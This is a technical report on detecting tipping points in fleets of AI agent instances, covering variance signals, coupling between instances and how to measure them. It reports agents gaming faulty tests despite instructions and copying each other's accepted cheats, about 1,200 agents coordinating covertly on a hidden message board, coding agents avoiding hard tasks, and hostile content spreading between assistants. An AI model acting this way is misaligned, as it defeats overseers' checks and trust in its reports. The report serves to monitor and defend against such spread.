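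The researchers estimated the average daily change in population at each population size. They found a large, stable population and a smaller, unstable one that marked the threshold for collapse. If the gap between the two shrank to zero, they would meet at a saddle-node. The gap was 19.0 residents in the unmodified community. Prompting about half the residents to reject benevolence reduced it to 5.4, and prompting them to reject power reduced it to 11.2, while prompting them to reject tradition widened it to 21.4.

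Slower recovery went with a smaller gap, which is the sign of slowing down described earlier. Converted with the one-unit equation, the correlations between successive days imply these recovery times:

| Condition | Gap, in residents | Correlation between successive days | Implied recovery time, 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |
| Unmodified | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
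| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |

These times are probably overestimates, because the runs started with between 3 and 33 residents, and part of the correlation comes from populations still growing or shrinking towards their usual size. Conditions also stayed fixed within each run, so no community was observed moving gradually towards collapse.

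Zhang and colleagues varied the share of residents with a given value between runs and reported sudden changes at intermediate shares. But they ran only three simulations at each of five levels, which is too few to tell a sudden change from a steep but continuous one.

As with the opinion groups, the slow quantity is a property of the whole community, so only a snapshot of many communities could show it. Halving λ would double the variance of population counts across communities if the random disturbances stayed the same size.

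### Fluctuations that peak without a tipping point

A rise in the fluctuations of a group's average can also be a false alarm. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged agents on a square grid with edges that wrapped around. Each agent held a yes or a no, saw its four neighbours' states, and replied with the state it wanted. The study varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. It used three small open models, grids of 100 to 1,225 agents, and roughly a billion queries.

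At low temperatures, nearly all agents agreed. As the temperature rose, agents running two of the three models became clearly more divided, and for all three models the measured fluctuations in the grid's average peaked at an intermediate temperature. A peak like this marks a phase transition in a magnet. With phi4-mini, the peak grew with the size of the grid at the rate expected for a standard magnet (an exponent of 1.75 ± 0.13, against a theoretical value of 1.75).

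Yet phi4-mini's agents hardly influenced each other. De Nobili fitted the log-odds of a yes to 2(h̃ + J̃k), where k is the sum of the four neighbours' states, with yes counted as 1 and no as −1. J̃ measures the influence of neighbours and h̃ measures the agent's own bias. For phi4-mini, J̃ was about zero at every temperature, while h̃ fell from about 2.7 to almost zero by a temperature of 0.3. The agents had agreed because they shared a preference. A higher temperature weakened that preference in each agent separately, which produced a smooth crossover with no tipping point.

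Llama 3.1 8B showed the strongest influence between neighbours, with J̃ of about 0.35 and h̃ of about 2.8 at the lowest temperature. The four neighbours' states add up to 4m on average, so in De Marzo's terms β = 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 and the bias h = 2.8/1.4 = 2. At β = 1.4, a second stable state can exist only if the bias is below De Marzo's boundary of 0.11. By this rough conversion, which ignores the layout of the grid, the bias was about 18 times that limit.

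The two studies are compatible. De Marzo's agents read 49 opinions on a named topic, whereas De Nobili's read four bare answers and had little other information. De Nobili also found in early tests that changing the prompt could drastically alter the balance between influence and bias. An operator therefore cannot assume that β and h from a published study apply to a fleet with other prompts.

Some of the measured peak may have a more mundane cause. To offset the models' preference for yes, De Nobili swapped the two labels in half of the runs and then pooled both halves. With Mistral 7B, the grid's average was near 1.0 in the ordinary runs and −0.5 in the swapped ones. Pooling the magnitudes 1.0 and 0.5 produces a variance of 0.0625 even if neither half fluctuates at all. De Nobili's measure multiplies this by the number of agents and divides it by the temperature. For 1,225 agents at a temperature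 of 1.2 the result is 64, and the measured peak was about 80. (The two averages come from a smaller grid, so the comparison is approximate.)

De Nobili measured how the grid's average varied over time and between runs, not how agents differed at one moment. But V, the variance of the individual states, would also have misled an operator. With Llama, the average fell from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.3, so V would have risen from almost zero to more than 0.9.

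### Groups with no settled state beforehand

In some experiments the group starts without a settled choice, so there is no earlier state to become unstable. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which agents were repeatedly paired at random and each chose one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. The agents remembered their recent rounds, and nearly all groups ended up using a single word.

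Individual agents' preferences did not reliably predict which word won. Groups could exaggerate a preference, develop one that no single agent had, or settle on the word that agents initially disfavoured. In small groups, early chance choices often decided the outcome, but above a certain size the same word won every time. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of words, groups of Llama agents reversed the individual preference once they had six or more members.

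A snapshot at the start would have contained empty memories and some first guesses, and one at the end would have had no spread, because every agent was choosing the same word. Neither would have shown how close the group was to another state. An operator who merged several small groups into a large one could therefore get a different convention without seeing any warning in the small groups.

In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, recommendation counts also started from zero. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight parallel populations in which agents saw the earlier counts, and another eight in which the list was also sorted by those counts. Each population had 720 agents and the same 48 songs. When the list was unsorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did in 12 of the 13 models. When it was sorted, they did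 so in all 13.

An early count would thus have helped forecast which songs would win. This forecast relies on a lead that has already formed, not on any slowing down. The agents' early leads also tended to last, whereas in 15 of 16 groups in the original human experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs' own appeal.

It is unclear whether better models will make such shifts rarer. In Hashemi's experiment, models that scored higher on a general capability index herded less, but De Marzo and colleagues found that within three model families, the larger model usually followed the majority more strongly. Hashemi's agents chose songs after reading the lyrics, while De Marzo's chose between two labels, which gave them less to judge for themselves. This could explain part of the difference.

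### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

Flint and colleagues measured how a model responds to each possible memory, then simulated groups of 10,000 or more agents with those responses. They also used the measurements to calculate whether a consensus is stable. They wrote equations for a very large group and computed the rate at which a small departure from consensus grows or shrinks. λ is that rate with its sign reversed, so they could calculate it without observing fluctuations in the group.

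Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used this approach to predict abrupt cascades. Each of their 1,000 agents saw a social media post and how many of the accounts it followed had already shared the post, then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined could reconsider when more of those accounts shared the post, but agents could not undo a share. The driver was the seed fraction, the proportion of agents that shared the post at the start.

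The type of transition depended on the network. On a sparse random network, where agents had two contacts on average, the final reach of three posts grew smoothly with the seed fraction. A fourth post, about gun ownership, jumped to 73% of the agents from a seed of 1.6%. On a denser random network, and on one with a few heavily connected hubs, all four posts had an abrupt threshold, at a seed fraction between about 6% and 21% depending on the post and network.

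It makes sense that the gun post was the exception. On the sparse network, an agent reached through one contact has two other contacts on average, so a cascade can grow from very few seeds only if one sharing contact persuades an agent to share at least roughly half the time. Among agents with one sharing contact out of three, 82% shared the gun post, and at most 23% shared each of the other posts.

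The prediction starts with a single agent. Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times whether it would share a post when s of its k contacts had done so, for each relevant s and k. This gave a probability f(s, k). Because an agent gets a new chance whenever another contact shares, the probability that it has shared by the time s contacts have done so is

F(s, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(s, k)]

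If f is 0.1 after the first contact and 0.3 after the second, for example, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37.

The next step uses the network. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared, and ρ₀ the seed fraction. At the end of the cascade,

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) A(q)

where A(q) is the average of F over the agents at the ends of links, if each of their other contacts has shared with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly leads to its smallest solution, which gives the final reach. As ρ₀ increases, that solution can merge with a second one and disappear. The process then continues to a much larger solution, and the predicted reach jumps. This too is a saddle-node, found by calculation.

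The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the thresholds, although one post, and to a lesser extent another, spread slightly earlier than predicted. They worked only because the measurements included how many contacts an agent had. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of contacts and used an average response, they misjudged how far the cascades would reach, most severely on the network with hubs.

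To use this method, a fleet operator needs a copy of the model, the prompts that instances receive and a map of how many others each instance sees, but no old logs or fluctuations. The operator can calculate the threshold in advance and compare it with the share of instances that show the behaviour now. If the threshold is 10% and the current share is 2%, the share is still 8 percentage points below the threshold. V adds nothing to this comparison, because for permanent yes-or-no behaviour it can be calculated from the share alone.

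The measurements take about two million queries per post. Baumann and Starnini tested one small model, one prompt and four posts, and their agents had no memory. An instance that remembers past conversations may respond differently each time. The operator would also have to repeat the measurements after any change to the model or prompt.

Some evidence suggests that measured responses carry over to new situations. *Physics of Agents* (2026) describes a related model in which agents change their opinions to reduce the social pressure from those they are linked to. The model accurately predicted group behaviour on questions and kinds of network that were not used to fit it. On questions with a correct answer, agents that held that answer had more influence than those that did not, so the content of an opinion may matter as well as its popularity.

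### Cheating that nobody has tried yet

Measuring responses is most valuable when a fleet's present behaviour shows no sign of a coming change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which agents worked on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

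In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents always worked honestly. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

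In a related experiment, agents had no earlier work to look at. None of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256. A snapshot of cheating at this stage would have had a mean, variance and skewness of zero for the teams of seven, and there would have been hardly anything to measure for the teams of 256. It would have looked the same whether the agents would never copy another agent's cheating or would copy the first example they saw.

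Agents can readily copy a teammate's cheating, but this varies by model. When Vaid added a single cheat, marked as accepted, to the record of teammates' work, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

A rough calculation shows how a fleet can be past a tipping point without any visible sign. In the networks, each agent had six neighbours, about 4.5 of which were not planted. If 44% of those copy a cheat, one cheat leads to about two more in the next round. This estimate is probably too high, because neighbours overlap and some agents saw several cheats. But if R, the number of new cheats per cheat, is above 1, honest behaviour is already unstable and lasts only until an agent cheats.

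A series of snapshots could give warning if cheats keep arising independently while R, the average number of further cheats each cheat directly causes, is still below 1. Each independent cheat then leads to a cluster of 1/(1 − R) cheats on average, including the first. The average cluster grows from two cheats at R = 0.5 to ten at R = 0.9, and the snapshots could show this growth. If no cheats arise independently, no clusters form and R can pass 1 unnoticed.

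Agents can also start cheating without seeing another agent cheat. In the first round, 11% of the 191 agents that were free to choose cheated. The planted cheater's example can account for at most 3%, because only six of those agents were its neighbours. Vaid's follow-up experiment suggests that the others were responding to their teammates' failures. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with almost none of those that saw an empty record. The pressure to cheat was therefore visible in the failures before any agent had cheated.

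Rejecting the cheats only partly protected other agents. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better in the networks, where they kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

A behaviour shift lasts by definition, and it is less certain that this change would. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in another experiment, agents kept the same conversation when they moved to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A fleet whose instances keep long conversations could therefore keep a copied habit for longer than one that restarts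 them often.

An operator can test for this weakness before any instance in the fleet has cheated. The operator would show isolated copies a harmless planted violation, then compare the share that repeat it with the share that commit it after seeing only honest work. Multiplying the difference by the number of instances that see each other's work gives a first estimate of R. Vaid used 78 to 84 agents per condition in most such comparisons, far fewer than the millions of queries needed for a full response curve. The test covers only violations that the operator thinks to plant, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the operator knows which instances see whose work.

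## Working out how the instances influence one another

*Coupling* is any channel through which one instance's behaviour changes another's. An operator needs to map it to see how far a copied habit could spread and to work out which combination of instances recovers slowly near a tipping point. The combination matters because V responds strongly to some and not at all to others.

### The channels

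Direct messages are the most obvious way for instances to influence one another. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the system of AI agents that solved a famous problem about fluid flow. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their own group. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the solution. OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, which linked the groups more loosely.

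Instances can influence each other through shared memory, without exchanging messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026) defines shared memory as persistent state that more than one party can read or write. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 instances of Claude that worked this way for two weeks. Each session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier ones. The instances shared only a code repository, which also held progress notes and small text files they used to claim tasks. Every instance could read what the others had written, so the fleet was close to one in which every instance is linked to every other.

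A third arrangement uses an orchestrator to coordinate the instances. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first the agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file, but they began to avoid hard tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor then had planners create tasks and workers complete them without coordinating with each other. Workers could still affect each other through the code and the planners.

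Users can also carry influence between instances. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who asked their personal assistants to read and edit documents, then passed the documents on. Hostile content spread through many assistants that had no direct connection. An operator who maps only the software connections would miss these links.

The slowest channel is retraining, in which records of what instances do now shape the next version of the model. This influence can be hard to trace. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from two outside mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Retraining affects a fleet only when a new version is deployed. Between versions, the weights are the same for every instance and carry no influence from one to another.

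The actual connections between instances may also differ from the intended ones. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A map based on the design would have shown no links between them. Records of which files and addresses each instance used are a better starting point, and an operator can keep those without keeping conversations.

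### Contact without influence

A record of contacts is still weak evidence of how strongly instances influence one another. Moltbook is a social platform on which all the participants are AI agents, with over two million registered. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared what agents there posted before and after each comment they made on another post. On average, an agent's posts did not become more similar to the post it had commented on. The result was much the same for a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

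*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on the same platform for a month and did find influence, but on other behaviour. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. The two studies are compatible if agents hardly affect each other's topics but do affect each other's tone and activity. An operator worried about dismissed alerts therefore has to measure influence on dismissals, because influence on another behaviour could be much stronger or weaker.

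The strength of a link also depends on the model. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, had one agent answer each question four times and stored the answer scored highest by an evaluator biased towards long answers. A second agent then worked with that store or with an unbiased one. With an older DeepSeek model, the biased store clearly changed the second agent's answers. The distance between the two sets of scores was 13.2, where zero means no effect. Having a language model summarise the stored answers cut this to 2.0. With a newer DeepSeek model and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was zero. The experiments were small, and the one on Claude was a single run, but they suggest that an upgrade could remove or create a link even if the same instances continue to share information.

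### Common causes

Instances can also behave alike because they share the same weights and often the same instructions. In one of Vaid's experiments, 133 of 408 agents in teams cheated in the first round, before any teammate's work was available to copy. Vaid traced this to one line in the instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents that worked alone with this line cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. A snapshot of the first experiment would have shown about a third of the agents cheating, which could easily be mistaken for contagion.

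Cursor's risk-averse agents are harder to classify. Lin attributes their caution to the lack of hierarchy, which would be a common cause, but the agents could also have become cautious by copying each other through the shared file. Cutting the links between them would help only in the second case.

Some common causes arrive suddenly, such as when a new kind of alert reaches every instance on the same morning. If such a shock moves all instances by the same amount, V does not change. In the invented fleet of six under heavy load, adding 5 points to every instance's score raises the mean from 12 to 17, but V remains 20 because each instance is as far from the mean as before. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.37 to 0.26 because its denominator, the mean, has grown. OpenAI moved its mathematics agents to a further trained model partway through the work. If all the agents had responded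 equally to the upgrade, V would not have changed.

An uneven shock, such as a partial rollout, does change V. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were uneven in this way. One came from an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April and withdrew four days later because it hurt coding quality. This change and two others each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

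### Finding the links by experiment

Observation alone rarely shows whether instances influence one another or respond to a common cause. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that, without strong assumptions, influence between people generally cannot be distinguished from the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with ties also tend to share an environment. Two instances that serve the same customer have both problems, because they read the same file, receive the same alerts and follow the same instructions. Moran's I would be high for such pairs even if the file had no influence on them.

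A long record helps somewhat in inferring influence. Yu and Liang (2026), in *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning*, infer links between places from *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one place's past improves a prediction of another's next value, compared with using only the second place's own past. This requires a time series for every unit, which an operator with only snapshots does not have. Yu and Liang also stress that these links are predictive, so changing the first place would not necessarily change the second.

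Fleet operators can avoid this problem by intervening on copies, as in the test with a planted violation. A similar test can measure coupling. Suppose an operator copies an instance and edits everything the copy sees of the others' work, so that they appear to dismiss alerts 10 percentage points more often than usual. If the copy's own dismissal rate then rises by 5 points and stays there, the others' influence is half as strong as the copy's tendency to return to its own usual rate. If it rises by 9 points, the ratio is 0.9. In a fleet where every instance gives the same result, the tipping point is a ratio of 1, at which a shift in the whole fleet would sustain itself.

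### From links to the variance

Masuda has worked out how the links determine V. As before, let zᵢ be the gap between instance i's behaviour and its usual value. The first step is to linearise, which means treating every influence as proportional to the size of the gap. This is reasonable while gaps are small. If all instances recover equally well and receive equally strong random kicks, the equation for each one is

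dzᵢ = (−κzᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼzⱼ) dt + σ dWᵢ

Here κ is the instance's *self-recovery*, the rate at which it would return to normal if all the others stayed at their usual values. Jᵢⱼ is how strongly instance j influences instance i. The ratio in the experiment above is the total incoming influence, Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ, divided by κ.

All N equations fit into one, dz = −Mz dt + B dW. The matrix M has κ on its diagonal and −Jᵢⱼ everywhere else, and B contains the strengths of the kicks.

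The second step is to find the covariance matrix **C**. Its diagonal holds each instance's variance over time, and its other entries describe how much pairs of instances move together. Pull and kicks balance when

M**C** + **C**Mᵀ = BBᵀ

For one instance this reduces to 2λ**C** = σ², the formula for the variance given earlier.

The third step breaks the fleet's movements into patterns, each a set of displacements that shrink in fixed proportion to one another. Two linked instances have two patterns. If both are displaced in the same direction, each slows the other's return and they recover at the rate κ − J. If they are displaced in opposite directions, each speeds the other's return and they recover at the rate κ + J. The patterns are the right eigenvectors of M, and the recovery rates are its eigenvalues.

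The *critical pattern*, v, is the one that recovers most slowly. Its recovery rate is the λ that reaches zero at the tipping point. With κ = 1 and J = 0.9, a pair of instances has a recovery rate of 0.1 for moving together and 1.9 for moving apart, so moving together is the critical pattern. Each instance's variance over time is 2.6σ², compared with 0.5σ² if the two were unlinked. But V for a pair depends only on the difference between the two instances, which recovers quickly. Stronger coupling has therefore reduced V from 0.5σ² to 0.26σ², even though it has brought the pair close to a tipping point.

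For a fleet of any size, V is the spread that remains after subtracting the mean, and its expected value is

V = [Σᵢ Var(zᵢ) − N Var(z̄)] / (N − 1)

where z̄ is the average gap. (This leaves out the spread that comes from instances having different usual values.) Any movement that the whole fleet makes together therefore drops out. Masuda measures how much of the critical pattern is lost in this way with its uniformity,

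ρ = (Σᵢ vᵢ)² / N

after scaling v so that its squared entries add up to 1. If the pattern moves every instance equally, ρ = 1. If its upward and downward movements cancel, ρ = 0. Near the tipping point, the critical pattern adds this much to V:

σ_eff² (1 − ρ) / [2λ(N − 1)]

The term σ_eff² measures how strongly random kicks excite the pattern. It depends on which instances the kicks hit, and Masuda computes it from the matching left eigenvector of M. If every two instances influence each other equally, and every instance gets independent kicks of strength σ, then σ_eff² equals σ².

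The formula's denominator contains λ, as expected, but also N − 1, because V averages over N − 1 patterns. Usually only one of them is slowing down. In a fleet of 100 with ρ = 0.5 and σ_eff = σ, this critical pattern adds only 0.025σ² to V at λ = 0.1. If the other patterns together contribute about 0.5σ², V doesn't double until λ has fallen to about 0.005.

### Even coupling cancels the signal

The critical pattern disappears from V when ρ = 1. Masuda proves that this happens in a broad class of fleets, those in which identical instances each have the same number of two-way links of equal strength and every link pulls instances towards each other. The equation for zᵢ shows why. If all instances are displaced by the same amount z, each has the same self-recovery, −κz, and receives the same total influence, Jz, where J is now the total incoming coupling. They all return together at the rate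 λ = κ − J. If only one instance is displaced, the others do not exert this influence on it, so it returns faster.

As λ falls to zero, then, the fleet as a whole loses its tendency to return to its usual behaviour, while the instances still hold each other together. V settles at a finite value, because every pattern it includes still has a positive recovery rate λₖ:

V = σ² / [2(N − 1)] × Σₖ 1/λₖ, summed over all patterns except the uniform one

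The majority-following groups of De Marzo and colleagues, whose slowing down was in the balance of opinion, behaved in this way.

Links that push instances apart have the opposite effect. Carlini's instances had some links of this kind, since when two tried to claim the same task, the second had to choose another. If all instances in a fleet avoid each other's choices equally, the fleet recovers fastest from disturbances that move all instances together and slowest from those that move some up and others down. V then reflects the full slowing down and equals σ²/(2λ).

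In the linear theory, influence must also return to its source if it is to lower any instance's recovery rate. An orchestrator that sends instructions but never reads the results is a common cause for its workers. It can pass its own disturbances on to them, but it cannot lower their recovery rates, because no disturbance comes back to be amplified. An operator can therefore start by looking for loops in the map, such as a shared file that instances both read and write, or a planner that revises its tasks in response to the workers' reports.

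### Four fleets

The following figures are calculated from Masuda's theory and don't describe a real fleet. The first three fleets each have 100 identical instances. In the linked ones, each instance receives a total coupling of 1, and the driver weakens self-recovery from 2 to 1.1 to 1, so λ falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0. In the unlinked fleet, λ equals the self-recovery. The hub fleet has one central instance with two-way links to 100 others, the spokes. Self-recovery in this fleet stays at 1, and λ falls because the links get stronger.

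| Fleet | V at λ = 1 | V at λ = 0.1 | V as λ reaches 0 | Variance of the fleet average over time, from λ = 1 to λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 0.50σ² | 5.0σ² | No limit | 0.005σ² to 0.05σ² |
| All linked to all | 0.25σ² | 0.45σ² | 0.50σ² | 0.005σ² to 0.05σ² |
| Ring | 0.29σ² | 1.05σ² | 8.4σ² | 0.005σ² to 0.05σ² |
| Hub with 100 spokes | 0.50σ² | 0.52σ² | No limit | 0.005σ² to 0.03σ² |

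Unlinked instances give the clearest signal. Each instance slows down separately, so all the patterns slow down at once and V grows tenfold. In this case, a snapshot of many instances replaces a long record of one. But because nothing links the instances, a common driver has to push them all toward their tipping points together.

When every instance is linked to every other, all patterns except the uniform one recover at a rate of about λ + 1. As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, V less than doubles, to 0.45σ², and it rises by only another tenth before the tipping point. An operator who saw 0.45σ² could not tell that the fleet had lost nine tenths of its recovery rate. If a change in the strength of the links drove the fleet to the tipping point instead, with self-recovery fixed at 1, V would stay at about 0.5σ² throughout.

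In a **ring**, each instance is linked to two neighbours with a strength of 0.5 each. The coupling is even, so the critical pattern is again invisible, but other patterns recover almost as slowly. In one, half of the ring drifts up while the other half drifts down. Most instances then have neighbours drifting the same way, so little pulls them back. At the tipping point this pattern still recovers, but at a rate of only 0.002. V grows by a factor of 3.7 between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1, and by a factor of 29 in all. V therefore gives more warning when links are sparse and local than when they are dense.

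The **hub** fleet is uneven, so its critical pattern appears in V. In that pattern the hub moves ten times as far as each spoke, and 1 − ρ is about 0.40. At λ = 0.1 the pattern adds 5σ² × 0.40/100, or 0.02σ², to the roughly 0.50σ² from the other patterns. V can grow without limit in this fleet, but it doesn't double until λ falls to about 0.004, when the links are within half a percent of their critical strength.

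Some of the calculations apply the theory outside the conditions it assumes. As λ approaches zero, random excursions grow until the linear equation no longer describes them. Masuda also assumes that each instance can be described by one number, that kicks have constant strength and that links don't change. The last assumption fails when instances choose whom to message. Influence may not be proportional either, because an agent that sees another cheat and copies it switches behaviour in a single step.

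### Where the warning goes

In the three evenly linked or unlinked fleets, the fleet average obeys the same equation as a single instance, with smaller kicks:

dz̄ = −λz̄ dt + (σ/√N) dW

The average's variance over time is σ²/(2λN), which grows tenfold as λ falls from 1 to 0.1, however the instances are linked. The links determine only how much of the slowing down also appears in V. In a large, densely linked fleet, almost all of the warning may therefore be in how the average varies over time, which one snapshot cannot show.

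Estimating that variance takes a long time. At λ = 0.1, two averages have to be about 30 time units apart before the correlation between them drops to 0.05. If a time unit is an hour, collecting the 50 samples that MacLaren and colleagues suggest takes about two months at that spacing.

In the hub fleet, the central instance's variance over time rises from 0.5σ² to 2.6σ² as λ falls to 0.1, while a typical spoke's rises only to 0.52σ². The orchestrator is therefore the best choice for an operator who can keep a history for just one instance. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025) found in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* that the variances of selected units gave better warnings than the covariances between pairs did, which supports watching a few well-chosen units.

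An orchestrator can also make the fleet average much more informative. Suppose it responds to the average of its 100 workers with strength 0.9, and each worker responds to it with strength 0.9. Every instance now receives the same total influence, so the critical pattern is uniform and V stays at 0.50σ². But the orchestrator passes its own random disturbances on to the whole fleet, so at λ = 0.1 the variance of the fleet average is about 1.1σ², more than 200 times its value without links.

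As with the separate opinion groups, dividing the fleet can make the warning visible in a snapshot again. If the 100 instances form ten separate groups of ten, with everyone linked inside each group, V rises from 0.26σ² at λ = 1 to 0.83σ² at λ = 0.1. The variance across the ten group averages is a stronger signal, rising tenfold from 0.05σ² to 0.5σ², but ten averages give only a rough estimate of it.

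Common shocks are a problem for any method based on the average, because they shift it by their full amount. A month with more varied alerts could therefore be mistaken for slowing down. To check for this, an operator could run some isolated copies that receive the same alerts as the fleet but read a frozen version of the shared file, so they would be exposed to the shocks but not the coupling.

Isolated copies would also allow a test that needs no long history. Suppose a lasting change in the alerts pushes every instance in the same direction with strength u. Isolated copies settle at a distance u/κ from their usual behaviour, and an evenly linked fleet settles at u/λ. The fleet therefore moves κ/λ times as far as the copies, which in the linked fleets above is twice as far at λ = 1 and 11 times as far at λ = 0.1. The operator needs one snapshot before the change and another after the fleet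 has settled. Settling takes about 30 time units at λ = 0.1. The change in the alerts must be small, because the test itself could cause an abrupt shift in a fleet that magnifies it elevenfold.

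## Choosing what to measure on each instance

The calculations so far describe each instance by a single number that can change by small amounts. A language model produces text and actions, so the operator has to construct that number. It should be fine-grained, because a coarse score misses small fluctuations, and it should track the behaviour the operator is worried about. It should also reflect what the instance has accumulated in its context and memory, since a fresh copy of the model has nothing to recover from. Measuring the instance must not change it.

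### One yes-or-no answer per instance

Suppose the operator shows every instance one alert and records 1 if the instance dismisses it and 0 if it doesn't. If a share p of the instances dismiss the alert, the snapshot consists of a share p of ones and a share 1 − p of zeros. In a large fleet, p then determines both statistics:

V = p(1 − p) and g₁ = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

At p = 10%, V is 0.09 and the skewness is 2.67, and neither adds anything to the mean.

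The conformity model of De Marzo and colleagues, in which the variance V is 1 − m², shows how misleading the variance can be. In one case, β = 1.5 and the agents' own bias slowly turns against the majority opinion. With no bias, 93% of agents hold that opinion and V is 0.26. At the tipping point, 79% hold it and V is 0.67. This 2.5-fold rise on the way to a real tipping point looks like a successful warning.

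Agents that ignore each other have no tipping point, but V would rise just as much among them if the share choosing the first option fell from 93% to 79%. In both cases, V rises only because the mean changes.

### Several answers per instance

Each yes or no answer has an underlying probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability by giving a model the same query many times, or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A fleet operator could likewise ask each instance the same question k times and use the share of dismissals as that instance's score.

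Chance affects this score. An instance with a true dismissal rate of 5%, asked 20 times, dismisses nothing 36% of the time and dismisses two or more alerts 26% of the time. Identical instances would therefore get different scores, and the differences add to V:

Var(measured rate) = Var(true rate) × (1 − 1/k) + p̄(1 − p̄)/k

Here p̄ is the fleet's mean rate. With k = 1, the first term vanishes, which leaves the yes-or-no result. With k = 20, the noise term nearly doubles, from 0.0024 to 0.0045, when the mean rate rises from 5% to 10%, even without any slowing down.

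Since the operator knows k and p̄, the noise can be subtracted:

Var(true rate) = [kV − p̄(1 − p̄)] / (k − 1)

Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in two snapshots, so their variance is 0.0016 in both. If the mean rises from 5% in the first to 10% in the second, the measured V rises 55%, from 0.0039 to 0.0060. The formula gives 0.0016 for both.

The correction removes the noise only on average. In a single snapshot, the remaining error can be larger than the true variance, and the corrected value can even be negative. Asking each instance more questions reduces the noise. In this example, at a mean of 5%, noise makes up 61% of V with 20 questions per instance and 23% with 100. For a fleet of 300, 100 questions per instance requires 30,000 answers per snapshot.

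The formula also assumes that an instance is equally likely to dismiss each alert in the set, which is rarely true. In an extreme case, every instance always dismisses one of the 20 alerts and never the other 19. Every instance then scores 5%, so V is zero and the formula returns −0.0025.

A safer method is to give the whole set to two temporary copies of each instance. Call the two scores aᵢ and bᵢ. Then

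Var(true rate) ≈ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (N − 1)

This is the covariance between the two sets of scores. Random errors in one copy's answers are unrelated to those in the other's, so they cancel on average, whatever the mix of alerts. The method also works for scores not based on yes-or-no answers.

### Probabilities, log-odds and distances

If the operator can read the model's word probabilities, one pass gives the probability of "dismiss" without any sampling noise. (A model that reasons before it answers still needs several runs, because the probability depends on the reasoning.)

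The spread of the probabilities depends on their mean even when each probability is known exactly. In De Marzo's model, the log-odds of choosing the first option, ln[P/(1 − P)], equal 2β(m + h). A given change in an agent's bias therefore always moves the log-odds by the same amount, but it moves the probability by about P(1 − P) times that amount. This multiplier is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.09 at 10%. If the mean rate rises from 5% to 10% and the spread in log-odds stays the same, the variance of the probabilities grows about 3.6-fold.

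Computing V from the log-odds avoids this if disturbances in a real fleet have a constant size on that scale, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do. It also requires word probabilities or a great many samples, because an instance with no dismissals in 20 answers has an estimated log-odds of minus infinity. The operator should choose the scale before the first snapshot, because choosing it later could create or hide a trend.

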